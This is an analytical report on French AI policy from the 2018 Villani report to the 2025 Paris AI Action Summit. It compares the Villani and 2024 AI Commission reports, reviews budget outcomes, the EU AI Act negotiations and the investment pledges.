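# French AI policy from the Villani report to the Paris summit, 2018–2025

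## The 2018 Villani report and what the state did with it

France has had a national policy on artificial intelligence (AI) since March 2018, when President Emmanuel Macron announced a strategy based on a report by Cédric Villani, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician and member of parliament. Villani asked the state to steer AI towards the public interest. In 2024 an official commission put investment and national capacity first, and the summit France hosted in Paris in February 2025 had a similar emphasis. To judge how far French policy moved, we need to know what Villani proposed and how much of it the state carried out.

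In this report, "ethics framing" means treating AI policy first as a question of public interest, fairness, transparency and democratic control. "Innovation-first policy" means treating it first as a question of investment, national capacity and few obstacles to developers. The Villani report contains both. "Existential risk" is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ends humanity's control over its future. "Loss of control" is narrower and means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions.

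Villani's *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (2018) resulted from a mission that Prime Minister Édouard Philippe commissioned, which ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. Six people are listed as members of the mission, four from the French Digital Council (an advisory body), one from the computer science institute Inria and one from the defence procurement agency. The team visited Palo Alto, Beijing, Tel Aviv and other centres of AI research. It also heard from hundreds of experts and, through an online platform, thousands of members of the public.

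### The six parts and their central claim

The report opens with data and industrial policy, then turns to public research, employment, ecology, ethics, and inclusion. The first part is about 42 pages long and the ethics part about 20. Villani said that length did not reflect importance, and explained that the data proposals supported all the others.

The mission wanted a permanent public laboratory to forecast changes in work and test responses on the groups most exposed to automation. It also questioned how France pays for vocational training. Companies contribute in proportion to their payroll, so a software firm with few employees can transform a whole industry without helping to retrain other companies' staff. The mission proposed a platform where consumers could compare the environmental footprint of digital services, and research into chips that use less energy. It also set a target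 for women to make up 40% of students in digital subjects by 2020.

Villani tied these parts together with the claim that AI is "not an end in itself". He concluded from this that people and machines should work together in ways that free workers rather than alienate them, and that AI should reduce inequality where it can. He also concluded that citizens should be able to understand the technology, and that the speed of its deployment should not prevent a political debate about its purposes.

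In the industrial chapters, Villani also used the phrase to argue about how to spend public money. He wanted the state to set large practical goals and let companies and researchers find the means. Examples included detecting disease early, improving care in areas without enough doctors, and making city transport emission-free. He advised against developing AI for its own sake, and argued that progress on such goals would both serve the common good and improve economic performance.

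This reasoning also guided the choice of priority sectors: health, ecology, transport and defence. The mission judged that each served the general interest, offered France and Europe a possible comparative advantage and needed the state to organise it. Villani also looked for sectors with enough data or expertise to start quickly, and for techniques that could be used in more than one field. The need for state action weighed heavily in the choice. He left out banking and insurance, which are also French strengths, because private firms were already driving AI there and did not want the state involved.

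### The ethics proposals

Villani concentrated on the algorithms that already influence access to credit, jobs and information, rather than on speculation about AI's existential threats. He started with the "black box" problem. A conventional program might refuse a loan because the applicant's income falls below a fixed threshold, and anyone can look up that rule. A deep neural network, the most effective technique of the time, reaches its answer through hundreds of thousands or even millions of numerical values set during training, so nobody can trace why it refused the loan. Villani argued that society could not accept unexplained decisions in areas such as housing, justice and health. He asked the state to fund research on models that are easier to explain, interfaces that make results intelligible to users, and the psychology of what counts as a satisfactory explanation. He took this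 research agenda from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department.

Research would take time, so the mission also proposed a body of certified public experts to audit algorithms and databases. Courts, independent regulators and the Defender of Rights, France's ombudsman, could call on them. The auditors would not always need the source code. To test a recruitment site for sex discrimination, they could submit large numbers of CVs from men and women with the same careers, then compare the interviews and salaries offered. The law could require the site's owner to open a technical interface for such tests. Villani also wanted journalists and associations to get help with their own audits, because French groups had far fewer resources than ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation.

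Villani also proposed requiring developers to carry out a discrimination impact assessment, modeled on the privacy assessment that European data protection law already required of companies for some data processing. Free software would guide smaller firms through it. He also saw a gap in the law, which protects individuals and their personal data. An algorithm that sends more police patrols to certain districts may harm everyone who lives there without singling out any person. He proposed developing collective rights over data and letting people who bring a class action over data obtain compensation, since French law allowed them only to stop the infringement.

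Engineering schools and computer science courses taught almost no ethics, and the mission wanted all of them to include it. Students would learn the concepts they needed to recognise moral problems in their work, including problems the law does not cover. Law students would learn some computer science.

Villani's proposals on automated decisions could build on the French Data Protection Act, which since 1978 had barred courts and other authorities from making decisions with legal effects based solely on an automated profile. He considered this principle newly urgent because of predictive policing and American software that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. He warned that a judge who can follow a score will find it hard to justify departing from it. Villani called for a procedure, fixed in advance, that always assigns responsibility to a human, and asked whether some decisions should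 remain entirely closed to machines, though he did not list any. He was even more cautious about lethal autonomous weapons, saying that France could promote international rules, but without giving up advanced capabilities beforehand.

The last mechanism was an ethics committee for digital technology and AI, which the law would establish and organise. It would work independently, lead public debate and issue recommendations, for example on self-driving cars, that developers could use as a benchmark.

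Few of these measures would keep a product off the market. Companies would assess their own systems, the committee would advise, and the auditors would mostly intervene after a complaint or during an investigation. Villani saw this as an advantage, and praised the move away from prior authorisation in data protection because it left manufacturers room to innovate. He also argued that if the state ignored discrimination, public distrust would hold AI back.

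### An industrial plan built on sovereignty

The economic chapters start with data. Machine learning systems need large amounts of it, and a few American and Chinese companies largely controlled it. Villani wanted France to treat data as a common good, meaning a resource for which a community sets the rules of use and governance. Companies in the same sector would pool some of their data, with the state as a trusted third party. In certain cases the state could compel companies to open data of public interest, such as traffic records. The mission rejected a general duty to share, partly because the largest internet companies might gain most from it.

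The mission proposed regulatory sandboxes to speed up experiments. In a sandbox, the state temporarily lifts certain rules, helps companies with their remaining obligations and lets them test products in real conditions. An application would count as approved if the authorities had not answered within three months. The mission also wanted public purchasing to provide a market. Villani put public purchasing at €71.5 billion a year and found that officials avoided innovative suppliers because they feared personal liability. He wanted to protect buyers who took reasonable risks, make wider use of exceptions to procurement rules, and negotiate at European level for the right to prefer European suppliers.

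Villani recommended four to six interdisciplinary research institutes with far less paperwork and substantial salary supplements. He argued that starting salaries for public researchers should at least double, or young graduates would continue to leave for large technology companies. He also recommended a supercomputer for AI to give the institutes and their industrial partners some of the computing power those companies already had.

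The report's recommendations rested on an argument about sovereignty. Villani wrote that France and Europe were in many respects already "cybercolonies", a term he took from a 2013 parliamentary report by Catherine Morin-Desailly. American platforms captured almost 80% of visits to the 25 most popular websites in France, and the French internal security service used software from Palantir, an American company. Villani argued that countries that lead in AI would capture most of its economic value and control the systems on which other countries depend. He concluded that the state had to act because markets alone would not secure Europe's independence.

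Villani treated ethics as a competitive asset. He described Europe's high standards of data protection as a strategic opportunity, and suggested that Facebook, Amazon and Google would have entered the European market less easily if those rules had existed twenty years earlier. His only evidence was that the companies would have needed time to adapt, but the claim shows that he thought regulation and industrial policy could serve the same goals.

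### What the government adopted

Macron announced the strategy at the end of March 2018. It had four strands: research and higher education, open data, support for the priority sectors, and an ethical framework for AI. The state planned to spend €1.5 billion by 2022. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a 2025 report by France's Court of Auditors (Cour des comptes), found that the government had relied mainly on existing programmes and funds to start quickly, and that officials had then failed to keep a rigorous account of the spending.

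The research institutes were the most visible result. In April 2019 an international jury chose four, in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and on the Côte d'Azur, which together held 150 research chairs. Inria estimates that in four years they and their partners brought together more than 500 researchers, funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, and trained over 13,000 people a year. The Cour des comptes said the priority given to research had kept France from falling behind. It was more critical of the process, noting that the institutes did not really start work until 2021 and that Paris-Saclay, a major university, may have missed out because the selection judged projects more than institutions.

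The supercomputer, Jean Zay, also opened near Paris in 2019, with a capacity of 16 petaflops, or 16 million billion operations per second. The American machine Summit had 200 petaflops at the time. Extensions brought Jean Zay to 37 petaflops by June 2022, but demand still exceeded capacity after each extension.

The state had more difficulty with health data. It set up the Health Data Hub to give researchers simpler access to the medical data of people treated in France, but hosted it on an American company's cloud service. In October 2020 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, said it could not entirely rule out American intelligence services requesting the data. The government promised to move the platform to a European host within two years but missed the deadline. In January 2022 it gave up asking the CNIL, the data protection authority, for permission to hold a copy of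 the main health database, and the platform's work proceeded slowly. This was an awkward outcome for a strategy that had begun with warnings about digital colonies, although the Cour des comptes also thought that the dispute over hosting had overshadowed the benefits of using the data.

France and Canada used their G7 presidencies to launch the Global Partnership on AI, which brings together international expertise on trustworthy AI, work, data governance and innovation. The ethics committee that the Cour des comptes describes for this period belongs to the defence ministry. It dates from January 2020 and gave an opinion on autonomy in lethal weapons in April 2021. The state also funded Confiance.ai, which produced more than a hundred software components to help industry make AI systems more reliable. These initiatives overlap with the ethics part of the Villani report, but none of them gives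 ordinary citizens a way to challenge an algorithm.

Villani had also asked for an interministerial coordinator, supported by a shared centre of about thirty specialists. At a hearing recorded by the Assemblée nationale, he recalled that the coordinator's post went to Bertrand Pailhès. The post was at first in a service of the prime minister. In March 2020 the government moved it to the economy ministry because of the strategy's industrial side, and the coordinator there had little more than one deputy.

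### What it left undone

The Court's budget figures show how the priorities changed in practice. They are approximate, since the ministries had great difficulty in reconstructing them.

| Area, 2018–2022 | Planned (€ million) | Committed (€ million) |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 |
| Higher education, excluding doctorates | 128 | 0 |
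| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

Research gained funding, while support for the economy lost more than two thirds of its planned funding, so industry did not simply crowd out ethics. The budget has no separate line for ethics, but that proves little by itself, since a law on audits or an independent committee would cost far less than a supercomputer. The Cour des comptes provides stronger evidence in its judgement that the first phase left aside most of the issues under the other strands announced in March 2018, including the ethical framework.

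The Court also sorted Villani's recommendations into those the state had largely carried out between 2018 and 2022, those it had largely carried out between 2022 and 2025, and those that mostly remained to be done. About a third fell into the last group, though the state may have taken first steps on some of them. The classification also draws partly on information from the national coordinator, whose own work it concerns. It therefore shows roughly how much the state carried out, but can't establish exactly what happened to each proposal.

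Education suffered most clearly. The planned funding for degree courses below the doctorate went unspent, although the research institutes did some teaching. The state cancelled a €77 million research programme on digital technology and education after more than two years of preparation, even though the prime minister had announced its launch. Teaching about the new ethical questions that AI raises was not a priority either, so no national programme supported Villani's idea of training engineers in ethics.

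The sectoral policy also had modest results. A dozen AI challenges helped ten companies and seven public bodies in the four priority sectors, but the sponsors later used the technology in only about one case in ten. Villani had wanted to double young researchers' salaries, but people in the field still cited uncompetitive pay as an obstacle to recruiting from abroad.

In November 2021, without first evaluating the results so far, the government announced a second phase to spread AI through the economy. The state budgeted about €1.06 billion for it, a third less than it had announced, and only €10 million of that went to helping companies adopt AI. By June 2025 the state had paid out €289 million for this phase. *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), published in February 2025 by the government's AI committee, the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, put investment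 since 2018 at more than €2.5 billion. Cour des comptes figures add up to about €2.1 billion in commitments by June 2025. The two totals may not cover the same money, because general innovation funds are difficult to attribute to AI. The Court's recommendations included more innovative public purchasing and the adaptation of all higher education to AI, both of which Villani had requested in 2018.

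## The 2024 AI Commission report compared with Villani's

On 19 September 2023, less than two years into the second phase of the French strategy, the prime minister set up a committee of experts with two chairs. According to the French Ministry of Culture (2023), its job was to adapt the national strategy and inform government decisions. The American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022, and generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, was spreading quickly.

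The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), published in March, quotes the commission's mandate, which was to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution". The government had therefore chosen a competitive aim before the commission first met.

### Members and method

The commission's chairs were Philippe Aghion, an economist who studies innovation, and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, an elite university in Paris. They and 13 other members met weekly with 15 rapporteurs. They heard from about 600 experts and stakeholders, and about 7,000 members of the public contributed through an app called Agora. The members gave the final text their general approval and described it as a "majority consensus", so a member did not have to agree with all 25 recommendations.

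Several members of the commission held senior posts in the industry. The French government listed Yann LeCun as chief AI scientist at Meta, Arthur Mensch as founder of Mistral, a French developer of language models, and Bernard Charlès as head of the software company Dassault Systèmes. Joëlle Barral came from Google. Other members included Cédric O, a former digital minister; Franca Salis-Madinier, an official of the CFDT trade union; and Isabelle Ryl, director of the Paris AI research institute.

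Villani's six colleagues all came from public bodies. They helped one member of parliament write his own report, so they are more like the AI Commission's rapporteurs than its members. Still, people who worked for AI developers helped decide in 2024 what France should do about AI, and nobody on the 2018 team worked for one.

### Innovation as a condition of control

The AI Commission argued that France and Europe had fallen behind and would lose control of their future if they did not catch up. Only 10 of the 100 most valuable technology companies were European. Investors put 20 times as much into AI in the United States as in France, or three to four times as much relative to the size of the economy. One American company had 80% of the world market for designing graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models.

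The 2024 report argued that using and regulating foreign AI systems would not be enough for France. It contrasted language models, which absorb the culture of their training data, with multiplication tables, which are the same everywhere and need no sovereign French version. ChatGPT, for example, credited the Wright brothers with the first aeroplane flight even when people asked in France, where the usual answer is Clément Ader. The report also argued that the state cannot safely use a model in defence or energy without knowing how it works, and that payments to foreign suppliers would worsen the trade balance.

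The 2024 commission rejected self-sufficiency as unaffordable and incompatible with an open society. It instead proposed "interdependence", in which France would excel at a few stages of AI production and use foreign products for the rest. It said French companies and public services should adopt AI without waiting for European tools.

The argument is convincing for sensitive public systems but weaker for regulation in general. The commission's members themselves cited the €32 million fine that the CNIL imposed on Amazon over its monitoring of employees. France could impose that fine without having built Amazon's system because it had legal authority over the company and officials able to investigate it.

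The commission's historical warning has a similar weakness. China's rulers restricted foreign trade in the 17th century, when Chinese income per head was 10% to 20% below that of Britain or France. Two centuries later it was five times lower. This may show the danger of isolation, but buying foreign technology, or regulating it strictly, is much less drastic than restricting trade.

Villani also worried about dependence, but he started from public goals and organised industrial policy around them. The AI Commission had many of the same goals, but thought France needed industrial capacity to pursue them.

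### The growth estimate

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission estimated that AI could raise France's annual GDP by €250–420 billion after ten years. The members calculated this range from the effects of two earlier technologies:

- If AI had the same effect as electricity in Europe in the 1920s, productivity growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points a year.
- If it had the same effect as digital technology in the United States in the late 1990s and early 2000s, the increase would be about 0.8 points.

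The Commission added these gains to expected French growth of 1.35% a year and assumed no corresponding change in employment. The lower case gives growth of about 2.15%. The higher case gives about 2.65%, the basis for its statement that growth could double.

The range therefore depends on AI resembling electricity or computers, for which the members had only limited evidence. In one American company, customer service staff became 25% more productive with an AI assistant. Two studies of consultants, managers and similar workers found gains of 25% to 35% on typical tasks. These gains on selected tasks cannot be used to predict how fast a whole economy will reorganise, and the members noted that electricity took about twenty years to raise productivity.

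The commission's members acknowledged other uncertainties. They expected the extra growth to end once all companies had adopted AI. AI could raise growth permanently if it also helped people produce new ideas, but the members considered that effect impossible to quantify. Weak competition could reduce the gains. They argued that the digital boom faded in the United States because a few very large companies discouraged new ones, and that these large companies already dominated the supply of data and computing power for AI.

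To assess AI's effect on employment, the commission analysed a survey by Insee, the national statistics institute. It compared 321 companies that had adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 with 897 that had not. Employment grew faster at the companies that had adopted AI, although those using it for administration or marketing reduced their mid-level administrative and commercial staff. The commission acknowledged that adopters might be taking business, and therefore jobs, from competitors. The data also ended in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. One study it cited found that work and pay fell for American freelancers after the release. The commission still expected AI's overall effect on French employment to be positive.

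### The six lines of action

The commission's first line of action was training and public awareness. It proposed public debates in "AI cafés", more training for workers, and degrees that combine AI with subjects such as law or biology. It projected that by 2034 France would need to fill about 56,000 jobs a year developing AI and 25,000 deploying it. Specialised courses had about 16,700 places, and the commission wanted at least three times as many.

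The second was finance. A "France & AI" fund would combine €7 billion from companies with €3 billion of public money, to support start-ups and help established businesses adopt AI. In the longer term, the state would change how it taxes life insurance so that more household savings went into innovation.

For computing power, the members set a target of at least 30,000 of the most advanced GPUs in private French data centres. They reached this number by estimating the needs of three groups:

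| Companies | GPUs each | Total |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 training their own large models | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 50 adapting existing models | 200 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 using models | 10 | 10,000 |

By comparison, Meta alone planned to buy 300,000 in 2024. The state would guarantee some of the demand for new data centres and help connect them to the grid. Companies that rented computing power for research would receive a tax credit if the data centre was in France.

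The fourth line, on data, included the most contentious change to existing protections. Since 2018, European law has generally let organisations process personal data without prior permission if they follow the rules and accept later checks. France kept prior authorisation for much health research, with up to three levels of approval. The members wanted to abolish these procedures and make the CNIL respond faster. They also wanted to add innovation to its mandate, appoint people with a wider range of skills to its board and give it more resources. For cultural data, they proposed a platform where AI developers could reach agreements with rights holders.

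The commission proposed an "AI exception" for public researchers, an experiment that aimed at "zero hindrance". It said that administrative work took up at least a third of their time and that companies commonly paid ten times as much. The experiment would set deadlines for answering researchers' requests and allow salaries above €80,000 a year without complicated arrangements. The commission also proposed at least doubling public funding for AI research. Villani had diagnosed the same problems, and the commission credited his report with prompting laws that made contracts and bonuses more flexible.

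Finally, the Commission asked France to use its forthcoming summit to found a World AI Organization, which would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. It would also assess scientific knowledge about AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. States and intergovernmental bodies would hold half the seats, and representatives of research, companies, public-interest organisations and territories would share the rest. An autonomous body could handle technical standards, to reassure people that companies were not writing their own rules. A separate fund would spend €500 million a year on public-interest projects, and large investors in computing power would reserve 1% of that power for developing countries.

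This last proposal would have added regulation rather than reduced it. Villani's ethics committee would only have issued recommendations, whereas the AI Commission wanted international standards with legal force. Those standards depended on a treaty, however, while France could largely change the health data rules on its own.

### How the two reports compare

| Subject | Villani, 2018 | AI Commission, 2024 |
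|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Use AI for public goals and build European independence | Catch up economically and gain control through innovation |
| Data | Treat data as a common good; pool it within sectors; create collective rights | Ease access; pool business data; explore collective governance |
| Privacy regulation | Welcome the move away from prior authorisation; allow compensation in class actions | End prior authorisation for health data; give the CNIL an innovation role |
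| Ecology | One of six parts of the report; compare digital services' footprints; develop low-energy chips | One recommendation; more transparency; research on low-impact models |
| Work | Public laboratory to test responses to automation; new training finance | Social dialogue; studies of jobs; large-scale training |
| Ethics institutions | Ethics committee set up by law; certified public auditors; discrimination assessments | Sector regulators with shared testing capacity; independent audits and certification |
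| Global governance | International rules on autonomous weapons, without giving up capabilities first | World AI Organization with binding standards |
| Money | Government pledge of €1.5 billion by 2022 | Request for €5 billion a year for five years |

The AI Commission's plan was also easier to turn into a budget than Villani's, because it estimated the cost of each of its 25 recommendations and named the ministries responsible. Ezratty (2018), a French technology writer, counted 135 proposals in Villani's report and thought it had serious gaps on industrial leadership.

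The largest omission from the 2024 report, compared with Villani's, is a means for citizens to challenge an algorithm. Villani's auditors would have worked for courts and the Defender of Rights, whereas the AI Commission supported audits mainly so that companies could prove their products reliable and regulators could apply the EU AI Act, which was then close to adoption. The Act partly overlaps with Villani's proposal, since it requires developers to assess high-risk systems before selling them. But none of the 25 recommendations would help someone who suspects that a recruitment program has discriminated against them. The AI Commission's members also opposed putting a single national authority in charge of the Act, because they thought each sector's regulator needed its own expertise.

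The two reports differ less over prior authorisation than they seem to, because Villani had already welcomed the shift that the AI Commission wanted to extend to health research. The Commission's members also shared his interest in collective data rights, and suggested that trade unions or associations could negotiate over data on people's behalf.

Other ideas from 2018 carried over with little change. Like Villani, the AI Commission wanted AI to improve working life, and it made negotiation between employers and workers the "cornerstone" of deployment. It repeated his recommendation to teach AI within other degree subjects. It also wanted the state to buy from innovative companies early and use AI to improve public services. The Commission supported open models, which outsiders can download and modify, and Villani had shown a similar interest in free software and open data.

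The commission's cost estimates give some idea of its priorities. Technology and industry would receive 45% of the money, and uses of AI in public services, health and education would receive 35%. Measures on ecology would receive €100 million over five years, less than 0.4% of the total. Research on the quantity and quality of jobs would receive €5 million. The table lists social dialogue at zero cost, presumably because employers and unions would do most of the work.

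The individual estimates add up to about €27 billion over five years, slightly more than the advertised €5 billion a year. The 2018 pledge was worth about €300 million a year, so the AI Commission asked for roughly 17 times as much. But its plan included €7.7 billion for a European chip industry and €9.5 billion for public services, health and schools, which the earlier AI budget covered barely or not at all. Without those two items, the request comes to about €2 billion a year, or seven times the 2018 rate.

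The government had promised the €1.5 billion, but nobody was obliged to provide the €5 billion a year. The state's total commitments from 2018 to June 2025 came to less than half of that annual sum, according to Cour des comptes figures.

### The members' industry ties

Some recommendations would have helped members' employers. Mistral could expect to benefit from an investment fund for French start-ups and from cheaper computing power. Both Mistral and Meta had partly opened their models, and the French Artificial Intelligence Commission recommended public support for open models, which it judged to be not significantly riskier than closed ones. It accepted that open models reduce the cost of producing disinformation by 70% and make it easier to create images of people without their consent. But it argued that restricting new models would not reduce the risk because models with these abilities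 were already in wide circulation. That argument works for the abilities of models available in early 2024, but it cannot justify releasing later models with new and more dangerous abilities.

Other recommendations were less welcome to the same companies. The commission wanted developers to be transparent about their training data so that authors and artists could enforce their rights. It also named Google as one of the three companies that dominated cloud computing, and wanted competition authorities to act before such companies gained control of AI.

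When the French government named Cédric O to the AI Commission in September 2023, it described him as a consultant and former secretary of state. In May 2026 he told a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, under oath, that he had co-founded Mistral. The chair of the hearing said that O had been a shareholder since April 2023 and had advised the company on public affairs until February 2024. He therefore had a financial interest in Mistral throughout the commission's work, and the official list of members did not mention this interest. Counting Mensch, two of the 15 members had ties to the company.

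The members say they served in a personal capacity, argued openly with one another, and reached their conclusions independently of government and Parliament. These safeguards would make it harder for one company to dictate the outcome, but they do not address the commission's independence from companies. A public declaration of interests would have let readers judge that for themselves.

### Parliament questions the chairs

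Aghion and Bouverot defended their plan on 26 March 2024 before the Senate's foresight delegation and OPECST, Parliament's joint office for assessing scientific and technological choices. OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024) contains the full exchange. Bouverot called Villani's report excellent and said the AI Commission had consulted him. She thought France now had to move faster and invest more.

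Senator Sonia de La Provôté objected that the AI Commission seemed to treat the protection of patients as an obstacle. She argued that settling the ethical and legal questions in advance, including doctors' liability, would make it less of an obstacle. Bouverot replied that the CNIL would keep its protective role and gain resources. If prior authorisation were no longer required, researchers would take responsibility for complying with the law and the CNIL would check afterwards. She warned that France might otherwise have to rely on medical innovations developed mostly abroad. Aghion added that the country had exceptional health data and could lead the field.

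Their reply explains the benefit of faster access but does not fully answer the objection. Later checks can lead to punishment for misuse, but they cannot make leaked medical records private again. The AI Commission had itself warned that technology was making it easier to identify people in anonymised data. Its main example of a medical breakthrough, a new antibiotic, also gives limited support to weaker controls on patient records, because researchers found the drug by training a system on data about molecules.

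The clearest concession was on ecology. Senator Ghislaine Senée asked whether anyone had checked the planned growth of AI against limits on energy, water and rare earths. Bouverot said the members regretted that they could not cover the subject better, and that few data were available. She wanted buyers to consider a model's environmental impact as well as its price and performance. Aghion hoped AI would help companies save energy and develop green technology, but agreed that the question probably deserved its own report. Neither cited any modelling of the kind Senée had asked about.

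Parliamentarians worried both that the plan was too expensive and that it was too small. Senator Christine Lavarde raised the state of the public finances. Aghion answered that the plan amounted to 0.3% of public spending, which he expected to rise by more than €200 billion over five years anyway, and that growth would later help repay the debt. The deputy Alexandre Sabatou doubted that €25 billion would be enough to compete with the American technology giants. He pointed out that Nvidia, the leading GPU designer, had spent 7.4 billion on research in 2023 alone, while Europe produced only 6% of the world's semiconductors. In reply, Aghion proposed using public money to attract private investment and aiming for the next generations of chips.

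Senator David Ros asked how people would be rewarded for the data they contribute to AI's growth. Bouverot described the proposed platform for authors and artists, but neither chair suggested paying the general public. Senator Pascale Gruny feared that low-skilled workers would lose their jobs and be unable to retrain. Aghion pointed to Denmark, which combines a flexible labour market with income security and training.

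The deputy Pierre Henriet asked who would ensure the recommendations were carried out. Bouverot returned the question to Parliament and asked whether the AI Commission might review progress, perhaps every six months. Aghion called for a national consensus on AI, like the one on defence, that would outlast changes of government.

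## The EU AI Act dispute and the 2025 Paris summit

In late 2023, while the AI Commission was still hearing witnesses, the French government was arguing in Brussels for lighter rules on AI developers. The European Union was negotiating the EU AI Act, a law that sets duties according to the risk an AI system poses. The European Commission had drafted it in 2021 for systems with a specific use, such as software that sorts job applications. ChatGPT raised the question of how the law should treat general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models, which companies can adapt to many tasks.

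### The dispute over general-purpose models

The European Parliament wanted duties to start with the companies that build foundation models. Under its June 2023 position, a developer would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with help from independent experts. It would also have to check its training data for bias, test the model throughout its life, limit its energy use and register it in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted works they had used.

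Spain, which chaired the talks for the member states, proposed stricter duties for more powerful models. The negotiators made progress until November 2023. France, Germany and Italy then rejected comprehensive regulation under pressure from their own AI companies, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The firm called this a U-turn and thought it could endanger the whole Act.

The three governments set out their alternative in a joint paper, which Reuters obtained. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would write model cards, documents that describe what a model can do and where it fails. Despite the word "mandatory", companies would choose whether to sign up and would have to follow the rules only if they did, according to The Decoder's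 *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. There would be no sanctions at first, though governments could add them later if companies broke the code.

The governments argued that risk comes from how people apply AI, so the Act should regulate applications rather than the technology. The same language model can translate a menu or rank job applicants, and only the second use can affect whether someone gets a job. But if the Act covered only applications, a company that built a recruitment tool on another firm's model would be responsible for the model's faults, even though it usually couldn't inspect the training data or correct a bias in the model.

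Cédric O, the former digital minister and by then a Mistral shareholder and adviser, helped organise an open letter in June 2023 in which more than 150 executives warned that the Parliament's text would damage European competitiveness. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued in November that if the law made companies building applications responsible for safety, they would demand safer models and developers would compete to supply them. This could work for large customers with the expertise to test a model, but less well for small ones.

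The French position was close to Mistral's, and O had served in the government, so it is plausible that the company influenced the position. But the government also had its own reasons for holding it, since French policy had aimed at technological independence since the Villani report. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in it. Although the sum was small, some members of the European Parliament complained because they had often heard Mistral described as an independent European alternative.

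Negotiators reached a deal on the Act on 8 December 2023. Three days later, Macron said in Toulouse that Europe could regulate faster and more strictly than its competitors, but would then be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. He added that Britain would have no such rules for foundation models, and that France and Britain were both far behind the United States and China.

Macron's argument has a gap because the Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, so American developers face the same duties there as Mistral. A stronger argument for his view is that compliance costs burden a small company more than they burden Google. No one could yet measure that burden in December 2023, because no duty had taken effect. Investors put €385 million into Mistral that month, so the prospect of the law did not deter them from backing the company most exposed to it.

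The final law kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and reserved the heaviest for the most powerful:

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models | Foundation models of companies that sign up | All general-purpose models, in two tiers |
| Main duties | Reduce risks, check data, test, save energy, register | Publish model cards | Document the model, respect copyright, summarise training data |
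| Extra duties for the most powerful | None | None | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure it against attack |
| Enforcement | Fines | No sanctions at first | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The law presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. In December 2023, probably only OpenAI's GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini exceeded that figure. Developers of open models outside the upper tier are exempt from most of the documentation duties, which suited Mistral. Companies can also use a code of practice to show that they comply, so the binding law kept part of the joint paper's method. France still withheld its support, asking for stronger protection of trade secrets, until shortly before the member states unanimously approved the text on 2 February 2024.

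### From "safety" to "action"

France then had the chance to set an international agenda by hosting the next AI summit. Britain had hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea had followed with one in Seoul in May 2024. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and held it in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair.

The organisers largely used "action" to mean adoption, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by Laura Caroli for the Washington think tank CSIS. Caroli thought Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity. The Paris summit received more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, whereas the British had limited theirs to 100 people from about 30. The larger attendance made agreement harder but helped France attract investors.

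Despite its new name, the summit covered more than business. Its five themes were public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance, most of which Villani could have chosen in 2018. The change is clearer in the announcements France prepared for the summit and in Macron's remarks on stage.

### The investment pledges

On the eve of the summit Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France over the following years. He compared it to Stargate, the $500 billion American data centre project, after adjusting for the size of the two countries. The money was overwhelmingly private or foreign and mostly meant for data centres. The United Arab Emirates pledged €30–50 billion, partly for a campus with a capacity of one gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. The Canadian investment firm Brookfield pledged €20 billion, and the French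 telecoms group Iliad €3 billion.

The total was about fifty times what the French state had committed to its AI strategy between 2018 and June 2025. But the two sums are hard to compare, because the state was paying for public goods such as research, while the investors expected to own what they built and profit from it. The first two pledges account for between nearly half and almost two thirds of the total, depending on how much the Emirates spend.

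The government had identified 35 sites for data centres, and in May 2025 the Emirati fund MGX, the public investment bank Bpifrance, Mistral and the chip designer Nvidia chose Fouju, south-east of Paris, for the largest campus. They planned to start building in the second half of 2026 and to open the first part in 2028. The campus would therefore provide no computing power in the first three years after the summit, and the €109 billion is best read as a measure of investors' intentions in early 2025.

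France's best argument to investors was its electricity. Macron contrasted its nuclear plants with President Trump's promise to "drill, baby, drill", and told the audience that in France they could "plug, baby, plug". France has low-carbon power to spare, since it exported a record amount in 2024. But hosting data centres does little for the sovereignty that Villani and the AI Commission had wanted. A data centre in France that belongs to an Emirati fund and runs American models on American chips brings tax revenue and construction work, but leaves France almost as dependent on foreign technology as before.

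In the same speech Macron promised to simplify procedures and said Europe had to get back in step with the rest of the world. His model for data centres and for AI in general was the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, which France had finished in five years with the help of a special law. That week the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by an AI system to obtain evidence from the company and prove its fault. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the directive, so Macron's speech did not cause the withdrawal, though both were moves towards lighter regulation.

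### The declaration and the two refusals

The summit ended with a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI "for people and the planet". CSIS counted 61 signatories, including regional blocs, compared with 29 at Bletchley and 11 at Seoul. China, India and the EU signed.

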